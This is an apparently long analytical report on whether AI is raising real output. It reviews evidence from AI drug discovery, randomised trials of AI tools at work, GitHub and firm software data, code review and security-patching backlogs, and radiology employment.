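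*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that the pattern reflects what each phase tests. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body handles it, and AI seems to help design molecules that do well on these measures. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues give AI less credit for the phase 1 results, because most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

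If the hypothetical company raised its phase 1 success rate from 60 to 87.5 percent and nothing else changed, its cost per approved drug would fall by 9 percent. Cutting phase 2 failures by a fifth is a much smaller improvement, but it would lower the cost by twice as much.

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval in the autumn of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts the FDA's decision in mid-March 2027. People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, combined physical simulation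 with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and the protein the drug blocks was already a known target. Nimbus's head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug."

Other candidates have failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS got no further than an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* also lists Recursion's REC-994, which showed limited efficacy, and a cancer programme that Exscientia stopped after a competitor's data suggested the approach would not work well. Failures are normal in this industry, so these cases are weak evidence, but they do suggest that these drugs face the usual difficulty of showing that they help patients.

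### Could AI ease the constraint itself?

Optimists can accept all of this and reply that AI need not be limited to the early steps, since it might also help companies choose better targets or improve the trials. Scannell and Bosley's model partly supports this argument, because small gains in validity have large effects in it. In the earlier example, with 10,000 candidates tested for each one accepted, raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.4 lifts the chance that a drug works from 6 to 21 percent. The recovery since 2010 is also evidence that better knowledge of which patients share a disease mechanism can raise the number of new drugs.

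The main question is whether AI can supply that knowledge from existing data. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, expects AI to transform health eventually but thinks biologists have barely begun to measure the relevant human biology. Until they do, she thinks AI may mostly help companies fail faster. Shaywitz quotes her as saying that the industry is getting good at making keys, often for the wrong locks. About a quarter of the drug–target pairs in development in 2024 involved only 37 targets. Koller proposes measuring how human biology responds when researchers disturb it, and using AI to build models of particular diseases.

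Companies have less financial incentive to improve disease models than to develop new molecules. A company can patent a molecule and keep most of the profit, but once a trial has publicly confirmed a mechanism, competitors can pursue it without having paid for the disease model that helped identify it. Scannell argues that private firms therefore invest too much in new chemistry and too little in better tests. If so, the bottleneck could last even where scientists know how to ease it, unless foundations or governments fund the work.

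Shaywitz expects AI to help find patients for trials, choose hospitals and draft regulatory documents. A larger gain would come from early signs, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predict whether a patient will benefit. Showing that a sign is reliable takes years of data on both the sign and the outcome, and regulators require strong evidence before accepting a sign in place of the outcome. Many trials also have a minimum length that depends on how fast the disease progresses.

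Investors disagree about how much AI will change drug development. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, quote one who expects it to disrupt the industry once enough cellular and population data exist, and another who fears that it will speed up paperwork but not the running of a trial at hundreds of sites. They also describe a phase 3 trial by Moderna and Merck that uses AI to choose tumour targets for each cancer patient. AI is part of the treatment itself in that trial, but it makes decisions about individual patients and doesn't develop a series of new drugs.

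The best evidence on targets comes from rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to identify the protein it blocks and to design the molecule. A lead investigator says that nobody had linked the protein to fibrosis before. In a phase 2a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity after 12 weeks had risen by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fallen by 20 millilitres on placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. According to IntuitionLabs (2026), the paper reporting the trial also acknowledged that AI-discovered drugs had failed in phase 2 about as often as other drugs.

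Rentosertib also shows how little time faster research saves overall. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts the work before human trials at about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years. Phase 1 began in 2021, and the main phase 3 results are due in October 2029, so the trials will take at least eight years. The whole path to those results is about 1.3 times as fast as with conventional research, and even instant research would have saved only another 18 months. The phase 3 trial, which treats about 320 patients for a year, will be a much stronger test of whether AI picked a good target, but one drug can't show how often AI picks good ones.

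## Randomised trials of AI tools at work

Researchers test AI tools the way drug companies test medicines, by choosing at random which workers or tasks get the tool and comparing them with the rest. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in skill and motivation, so a large difference between them probably comes from the tool. But a phase 3 drug trial measures whether patients get better, which is the result they care about. A trial of an AI tool usually measures how long a task takes or how good the work is, and the effect on the firm can be quite different.

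Suppose the invented insurer has 60 assessors who each decide one claim a day, and a payments team that can pay 70 claims a day. The company randomly chooses 30 assessors to receive software that doubles their speed. The assessors can now decide 90 claims a day, but the payments team can still pay only 70. If it pays claims in the order they arrive, about 47 of the 70 come from assessors with the software and 23 from the others. The trial therefore shows that assessors with the software have twice the output of those without it, whether the company counts claims decided or claims paid, but the company settles only 17 percent more claims than before. Part of the gap arises because the assessors without the software now have 23 claims paid a day instead of 30.

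A firm can reduce this interference by giving the tool to only a small group. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes trials in which an online retailer randomised shoppers and measured sales, which are much closer than task time to what a firm cares about. One trial covered 4.8 million shoppers, but the buyers who saw the AI features were less than 3 percent of the platform's active shoppers, so they were unlikely to affect what other shoppers saw. Because the group is so small, such trials are a weaker guide to what would happen if every shopper had the features.

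### The early trials

Most of the best-known trials took place before 2025 and are now out of date, because they tested chatbots and autocomplete rather than agents that carry out whole tasks. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarises these trials. Noy and Zhang found large time savings in professional writing, mostly for less skilled writers. Peng and colleagues found that programmers finished a task 56 percent faster with GitHub Copilot, and Cui and colleagues found that developers at work produced 26 percent more with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI helped consultants with some tasks and made them worse at others.

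*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes weaknesses in the coding trials. Peng's programmers wrote a very basic web server, a task unlike most programming work and probably similar to much of the AI's training text. Studies in real workplaces counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (changes proposed to a project). Those counts can rise without more work getting done, since AI may write longer code and a developer can split one change into two.

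Time per task can also mislead in the other direction, rising even when the whole process becomes more efficient. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing trial by Jia and colleagues with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers. A chatbot took over routine work and overall efficiency improved, but less skilled agents became slower. The chatbot had filtered out customers who were not interested, so the agents spent their time on harder cases. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker freed from one task does the others better, but in this trial the remaining work became harder.

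### METR's trial with experienced developers

Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoided the problems with counting code in their own trial. They recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did the researchers decide at random whether the developer could use AI for each task, so nobody could improve the result by splitting up the work afterwards. Developers could use AI on 136 of the 246 tasks, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

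Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of 39 and 38 percent. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specific to AI.

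Screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking what the AI produced. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. They reported that the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of their projects, and they lost more time on the tasks they knew best. This suggests that writing code was not what limited these developers. But Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown with only 16 people, and they warn against relying on the evidence for any one of them.

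For tasks of the same predicted length, developers wrote 47 percent more lines of code with AI. Counting lines would have shown a large gain, even though this trial found that the work took longer with AI.

The result applies to experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well. Becker and colleagues thought people working on new or unfamiliar projects might gain a lot, and better AI could speed up even these experts.

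### Newer tools, and developers who won't work without them

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI and the new recruits 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the one for the returning developers runs from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

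METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part for this reason, although METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged them. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task took.

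Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for three of them and save 5 percent on the other seven. If the developer submits only the seven, the trial finds a saving of 5 percent, but the true saving across all ten is 18.5 percent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this in METR's data. AI saved about 6 percent of the time overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. The same pattern may hold for the tasks they kept back.

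Surveys avoid the refusals, but respondents can again misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimated gain in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. So by the respondents' own account, much of the extra speed did not become extra value. Looking back, they put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, but METR's first trial, which ran from February to June that year, found that developers worked more slowly with AI while believing they were faster. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

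METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, fixed tasks, and randomising developers instead of tasks. Randomising developers would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit, but people who dislike working without AI could still refuse to join.

### An AI assistant for office workers

Unlike programmers, most office workers can't do much of their work alone. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft ran a trial of its own product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Copilot can summarise emails and video meetings, and draft emails and text in documents. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compares workers randomly given Copilot with colleagues who were not, over six months. It uses software records of what people did, so the results don't depend on anyone's impressions.

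| Activity | Before the trial | Change, everyone given Copilot | Change, regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, hours a week | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Blocks of time without email, hours a week | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Video meetings, hours a week | 5.2 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Documents completed a week | 0.76 | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |

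Regular users are those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Dillon and colleagues used the random assignment to estimate Copilot's effect on people who became regular users because they had received it. They could not just compare regular users with everyone else, because keen users may differ in other ways.

Email time fell by 31 percent for regular Copilot users, who answered about as many conversations as before. Meeting time didn't fall, although workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues argue that workers can change how they handle email on their own, but shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to accept a new habit. Few colleagues could have used Copilot to help make that change, since each firm could buy only 300 licences and the median worker had one close colleague with a licence.

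*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) suggests another possible explanation. AI summaries make meetings more useful, so workers may move more work into them and use up the time saved, much as people may wash clothes more often once they have a washing machine. The longer analysis counts against this, because the kinds of meetings people attended hardly changed and the time they spent in recurring meetings stayed the same.

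The evidence doesn't fully fit the coordination explanation either. Regular users finished documents with several authors in about nine days instead of twelve, while documents they wrote alone took as long as before. So Copilot sped up some shared work, perhaps because it helped people keep track of each other's edits. Workers with more colleagues who had Copilot didn't change their habits significantly more than others. But even in that group, only 37 percent of close colleagues had it on average, so the trial provides little evidence about teams in which everyone does.

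The trial gives some evidence that email was not the binding constraint, and weaker evidence that meetings were. Workers gained hours of uninterrupted time but completed no more documents. In a later version of the paper, Dillon and colleagues report that they could not detect any shift in the quantity or composition of workers' tasks. But the records do not cover the content or quality of the work, so workers may have used the time to do the same tasks better. Which firm a worker belonged to explained far more of the variation in Copilot use than the worker's previous habits did. Workers used it in 6 percent of weeks on average at one firm and 75 percent at another. Training and management may account for the difference, but the researchers could not observe either.

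### Randomising how the work is organised

To test how much management matters, researchers can give everyone the same tool and randomise how they use it. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) did this with 388 employees at the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Copilot. Some pairs followed a set procedure for using it together, and the rest worked as they liked. The main measure was the quality of the documents they wrote that day, so the trial can show whether one way of writing documents is better, but not whether better documents would help Gap.

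In an earlier trial, Otis, Clarke and colleagues measured business results but randomised only access to AI. They gave some entrepreneurs in Kenya an AI adviser and tracked their revenue and profits. The advice helped stronger businesses and hurt weaker ones.

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) combines the two approaches, with a fixed tool and a business result. It covers 515 start-ups in a three-month online programme run by the business school INSEAD. All received AI credits and software worth about $25,000, along with weekly three-hour technical classes. They also attended a weekly one-hour workshop, whose content was the only difference between the two groups. According to Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, 260 firms studied standard topics such as identifying customers, while 255 studied how other firms had reorganised their work around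 AI.

One example was FazeShift, which automates the collection of customer payments. Its workshop showed an eight-step process in which a clerk carried information between a spreadsheet, accounting software and a bank's website. Helping the clerk write emails faster would have left the rest of the process unchanged. FazeShift instead had AI do the whole sequence and left the exceptions to people. This is close to the chains of adjacent steps that Demirer and colleagues modelled.

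After ten weeks, the firms that attended these workshops had found an average of 8.8 uses for AI, compared with 6.1 in the other group, according to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*. Kim and colleagues report that the firms that attended completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to have paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They did not seek more staff, and the outside investment they said they needed was 39.5 percent lower.

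This trial tests for a binding constraint more directly than the others do. If access to AI had been all that held these firms back, the extra workshops would have added nothing, since both groups already had access. They added a lot, so knowing where to use AI was also a constraint. Because the researchers randomised whole firms and measured their revenue, they could not mistake a gain in one department for a gain to the business.

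Every firm in Kim and colleagues' trial had AI, so the trial can't show that start-ups that adopt AI do better than those that don't, though Clark (2026) introduced it as evidence of this in *Import AI 452*. Nielsen writes that the control group failed to profit from AI, but the trial can't show that either, because no group went without it. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes the comparison correctly. Separating the effect of the tools from the effect of the workshops would take four groups: one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone. The trial had only the two groups with tools.

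The revenue figure is also less reliable than it looks. Only about a third of the firms had any revenue at the start, and the gains were largest among the top tenth. If 90 firms earned $1,000 each and 10 earned $20,000 each, total revenue would become 1.9 times as high if the top ten rose to about $46,000 each and the others stayed the same. The actual gains were more widely spread, but a few successes could still account for much of the total. That may be why revenue rose so much more than the number of tasks completed. Another possible reason is that the workshops led firms to choose better tasks or launch their products earlier.

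The extra tasks were almost all internal, such as building products and making financial models. Firms that received the advice did no more selling or meeting with investors than the control group. This suggests that building the product was holding many of them back. A firm short of customers might gain much less from the same advice.

Some of the measures rely on what founders reported each week. A founder who has just heard how another company put off raising money may say their own company needs less money even if it doesn't. Thinking Aides' *The Mapping Problem* adds that the researchers didn't measure errors or the quality of the work. One firm replaced a part-time designer with AI, and another used AI to plan clinical trials, where a mistake might not show up within ten weeks. *The Mapping Problem* also notes that one category of AI use combined using AI in a firm's strategy with offering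 AI as a feature of its product. Some of the extra revenue may therefore have come from selling better AI products, with little change in how the firm worked.

The typical firm in the trial had a team of four, which can reorganise its work in days. AT&T needed two to three years of preparation to convert a single telephone exchange. A large company that sent its managers to the same workshops would still have to change jobs, software and agreements between departments. Nobody has yet run this experiment on large companies.

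## Software development: from code written to software used

Almost every step of software production leaves a record, so economists can see where a gain shrinks even without a randomised trial.

A developer writes lines of code and saves related changes as a commit, with a short description. When a feature or repair is ready, the developer opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to add those commits to the project's main copy. In code review, a colleague reads the changes, asks for corrections, and then merges or rejects them. The team periodically packages the merged changes as a release, a numbered version that people can install. Lines, commits and pull requests are outputs of tasks, and the headline outcome is software that people use.

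### What developers on GitHub produced with AI

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the public work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They dated each developer's first use of an AI tool from Microsoft's records and from traces the tools leave, such as a settings file that Claude Code reads. They then compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same time the previous year, because many developers in the same year may have been using AI privately.

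There were three kinds of tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents write and test code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work alone and submit a finished pull request. The table shows the increase over each developer's earlier output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column counts only the agents' own work.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
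|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate |

Adding the columns gives the commonly quoted totals of about 180 percent for commits, 50 percent for projects and 30 percent for releases. The release total excludes autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves.

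Developers chose when to adopt these tools and may have done so just as a busy period began. To check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a 23 percent rise. Busy periods are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 109 percent rise for supervised agents. The release figures are weaker evidence because they cover only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting. Claude Code users published 29 percent more releases, while users of GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex showed almost no change.

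### How the shrinking gains give an estimate of σ

In the model that Demirer and colleagues use, each step combines the output of the step before it with human effort. Suppose the earlier step's output becomes A times as large and human effort stays the same. The later step's output is then multiplied by

(θ × A^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here θ (theta) measures how much the later step depends on the earlier one. If θ is 0.75, a 1 percent rise in the earlier step's output raises the later step's output by 0.75 percent. This is the weak-link formula for the whole economy, applied to successive steps of one process.

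Autocomplete directly affects only the writing of lines, so the formula must account for its effect on every later step. Autocomplete multiplied the number of lines by 3.28. With θ at 0.75 and σ at 0.25, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files. Using 1.54 as A then gives 1.30 times as many commits, and so on to releases. Demirer and colleagues chose these values of θ and σ because their predictions came closest to the measured gains. The last row of the table shows the predictions if σ is 1 instead, with θ set at 0.61 to match the measured gain in releases.

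| Gain from autocomplete | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Predicted, σ = 0.25 | 54% | 30% | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| Predicted, σ = 1 | 105% | 55% | 30% | 17% | 10% |

If σ were 1, the gain would shrink at a steady rate. Instead, the measured gain drops sharply between lines and files and then shrinks slowly, as we would expect if extra code is of little use without extra human effort.

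So most of the evidence for a low σ also comes from that one drop. If the calculation starts from files, σ = 1 with θ = 0.68 predicts gains of 32, 21, 14 and 9 percent for the remaining steps, which is almost as close to the measurements as σ = 0.25. Wordy AI code also inflates the count of lines more than the other counts, though Demirer and colleagues point out that developers accept or reject each autocomplete suggestion. The model assumes that developers don't move the time they save to later steps, and that θ and σ are the same throughout. Demirer and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, and 0.25 is better read as a sign that σ is probably well below 1 than as a measurement.

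If the fitted values are right, unlimited free code would raise the number of files by at most 59 percent and releases by about 9 percent, roughly what autocomplete had already achieved. Supervised agents raised the number of files by 187 percent, so they must be helping with later steps too. Gains at later steps have fewer steps left in which to shrink, so Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of the steps.

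### More apps, but no more use

A release matters only if somebody uses it. Demirer and colleagues found that Apple's App Store added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps in Google's store had been declining for years but recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000 a month. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

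Total use did not grow with the number of apps. Demirer and colleagues found that the total ratings or downloads each month's new apps received in their first three months were flat or falling in all three growing stores. Over 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

Users' attention may be the next constraint, since people have limited time to spend on their phones and find most apps through search rankings and recommendations. The new apps may also be worse, because easier coding lets people publish ideas that were not worth the effort before. Demirer and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. Demand may also be slow to respond, since agents have been in wide use for little more than a year.

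But they go too far in ruling out that the new apps suit some users better. The share of iPhone apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, but if the number of new apps doubled in the same period, the number that found a small audience still rose by a third. An app that replaces a slightly worse one can also be valuable without adding to total use. Attention is less likely to be the limit for software that runs a payroll or a warehouse, little of which is in the app stores.

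### Work items at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton have better data on business software. Their records come from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams, and cover about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. Legal and security approval for AI tools took longer at some firms than at others, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that had not yet adopted the tools.

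Assistants had small effects, and only the 9 percent rise in commits was statistically significant. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. Chen and Stratton then counted finished work items, the entries in a team's to-do list that it closes once the code is in use. These rose slightly but not statistically significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Finished work therefore rose at most about half as much as pull requests. The items don't seem to have become larger, since the estimated time an engineer would need for each one did not change.

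The estimates are averages over whole firms, including engineers who may hardly have used the tools. Chen and Stratton blame the slower code reviews that followed the adoption of agents. Jellyfish, writing about an earlier version of the study, says engineers may spend the time they save on testing, or firms may use AI mainly for low-priority repairs. The limit may also be deciding what to build. Slower reviews show that reviewers are under strain, but faster reviews wouldn't help a firm much if it is short of good product decisions.

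### The firm that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per person within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

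The announcement changed little. Developers opened about 12 percent more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. Hao He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to each person's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers can't tell how much of it came from better AI. Adoption raised output by 44 percent in code projects begun since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the 12 percent rise was too small to distinguish from zero.

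The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, even though a target of this kind tempts people to split their work into smaller pieces. The added work also contained proportionally more features and repairs. Hao He and colleagues conclude that the developers were not just gaming the count, but they add that their checks don't show what the extra code was worth.

The company's total number of pull requests became 3.1 times as large, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped by changing what counted as enough review:

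| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By these figures, the number of pull requests that drew a written human comment rose to about 1.7 times its original level (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39), a rise only slightly larger than that in the number of reviewers. So each reviewer did about as much careful reviewing as before, and the company got past this limit by requiring less of it per change. Under the old standard, the same amount of careful review would have covered about 1.7 times the original volume instead of 3.1 times.

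Code quality did not visibly suffer, as the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. But this is a crude measure, since it misses defects that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. The company's bill for Claude Code alone rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

### Is review the binding constraint?

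All the evidence so far suggests that AI has sped up writing code much more than any later step. Only Chen and Stratton and Hao He's group measured review, and both found it under strain. Demirer and colleagues did not measure review, but in their data most of autocomplete's gain disappeared before anyone opened a pull request. Pull requests rose 11 percent with autocomplete, and releases rose 10 percent. With supervised agents, pull requests rose 65 percent but releases rose only 20 percent. This fits a constraint that moved to review and release once agents had made pull requests plentiful.

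The result from the firm that doubled its output is consistent with this, because that output was merged pull requests, which come in the middle of the chain. In the GitHub data, the gains add up to almost 150 percent for pull requests and 30 percent for releases, so a firm could double its pull requests and deliver only somewhat more to customers. Hao He and colleagues had no data on finished features or sales, so nobody knows whether that happened here. The firm also set no limit on AI spending and encouraged everyone to use the tools, which helps to explain why its gain was so much larger than the 23 percent average at Chen and Stratton's firms.

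Review is also only one of several steps between writing code and delivering it. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* lists product decisions, design reviews, quality checks, legal compliance and the release process. It cites data on 28 million runs from CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests on code. Activity was high on the side copies where developers try out changes, but the flow of changes into main copies was flat or falling. A bottleneck at review could explain this pattern, but so could one in the automated tests or the release process.

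### Can AI do the reviewing?

People who think this bottleneck is temporary can reply that machines can take over review too, as they largely did at Hao He's company. Osmani reports in *Agentic Code Review* that GitHub's Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year, and that agents take part in more than a fifth of reviews on the site. Some companies have gone further, such as StrongDM, which instructs its agents that humans must not review code. The Debian project, by contrast, requires a human to review every change.

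*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers and a July and August 2026 survey of 2,590 at a large company where AI was widely available. Developers said that AI reviews helped with quality and speed, and 71 percent said their own reviewing had shifted towards larger questions, such as a change's design and purpose. But those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. This comparison may understate AI's benefit, because the most overloaded reviewers have the strongest reason to use it. Developers rated other remedies as more helpful, such as having authors check their work before submitting it and giving people time to review.

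Part of a reviewer's job is to judge whether a change is worth having, which automated tests don't cover. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of well-known software projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests, and they would have rejected many of them. The sample covered three projects, and the models were older, so the share rejected would probably be lower now.

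Merge speed is also ambiguous without a measure of later defects, because a fast merge could mean either that the code was good or that nobody read it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that in public projects on GitHub, pull requests written by agents were merged faster than human ones in every month studied. People also reviewed them less often, though that gap was narrowing. At Hao He's company, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size. The difference between these results may be due to how closely people reviewed the code.

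The supply of reviewers can shrink as well. A 2025 Harvard Business School working paper, described in Scientific American, indicates that AI leads open-source developers to spend more time writing code and less on tasks such as reviewing other people's contributions. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer advises firms to do the opposite, making coding teams smaller and shifting resources to merging, releasing and maintaining software.

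Automated review has already eased the limit on how many changes a company can merge. The evidence that it does so without reducing quality is weak, since it comes mainly from data on reversed changes at one firm. The evidence that it raises the headline outcome is even weaker, because none of these studies measures its effect on what customers receive.

### Security flaws: found faster than fixed

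Security flaws go through a similar series of steps. Somebody has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, report it to the software's maintainers, and write a patch to the code. Somebody then has to review the patch, and users have to install it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. Anthropic wrote in a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws and now depended on how fast they could verify, report and patch them.

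Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count for open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Openwall (2026), a security site, preserves the figures from May:

| Flaws found by Anthropic's models | By 22 May 2026 | By 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over the five months from May, the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about 3 flaws a day. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports came in. Some delay is normal because a good patch takes time, but even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by May, more than 60 percent of the flaws reported by then would still have been open five months later. Some maintainers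 asked Anthropic to report more slowly, according to a news story reposted on longform.social.

Another queue has formed before the reports go out, as possible flaws wait to be checked. By November the models had flagged 37,966 of them. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 and judged 94 percent of those to be real. Anthropic calls this human checking the rate-limiting step. It has also sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without outside review, which leaves the checking to people who are already overloaded. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanning service, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

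VulnCheck, a security company, counts only 217 fixes. That figure comes from Anthropic's public list of individual findings, which shows about a fifth of them, while the 629 is Anthropic's own total for the same date. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

Firms that can pay for more staff have patched much faster. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in a single monthly update in July, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. By mid-November, the number of flaws disclosed worldwide in 2026, from all sources, had passed 100,000, more than double the 2025 total.

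Patches are only a step towards the main goal of fewer successful attacks. VulnCheck had evidence that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 officially catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, so many of the patches may have prevented little. A patch also protects only the people who install it, and installing many in a hurry has its own risks. Hendrix and Faler suggest that the rush to patch may be breaking things, citing a run of outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and elsewhere, but the link is unconfirmed.

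## Employment records and surveys: radiology, law and office work

Most work leaves less detailed records than programming does, so researchers rely on data about jobs, pay and hours, and on surveys of how people spend their time. Radiology has the longest history to study because AI has been able to do a visible part of the job for almost a decade.

### Radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images. He expected computers to replace them within five years, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*.

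Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) counts 25 FDA-approved AI products for radiology in 2016 and 253 new approvals in the latest year. But Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that US hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025 and that vacancy rates were the highest ever. Average pay was $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. If those figures are not adjusted for inflation, the real rise was about a tenth. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* gives a higher average for 2025, $571,000.

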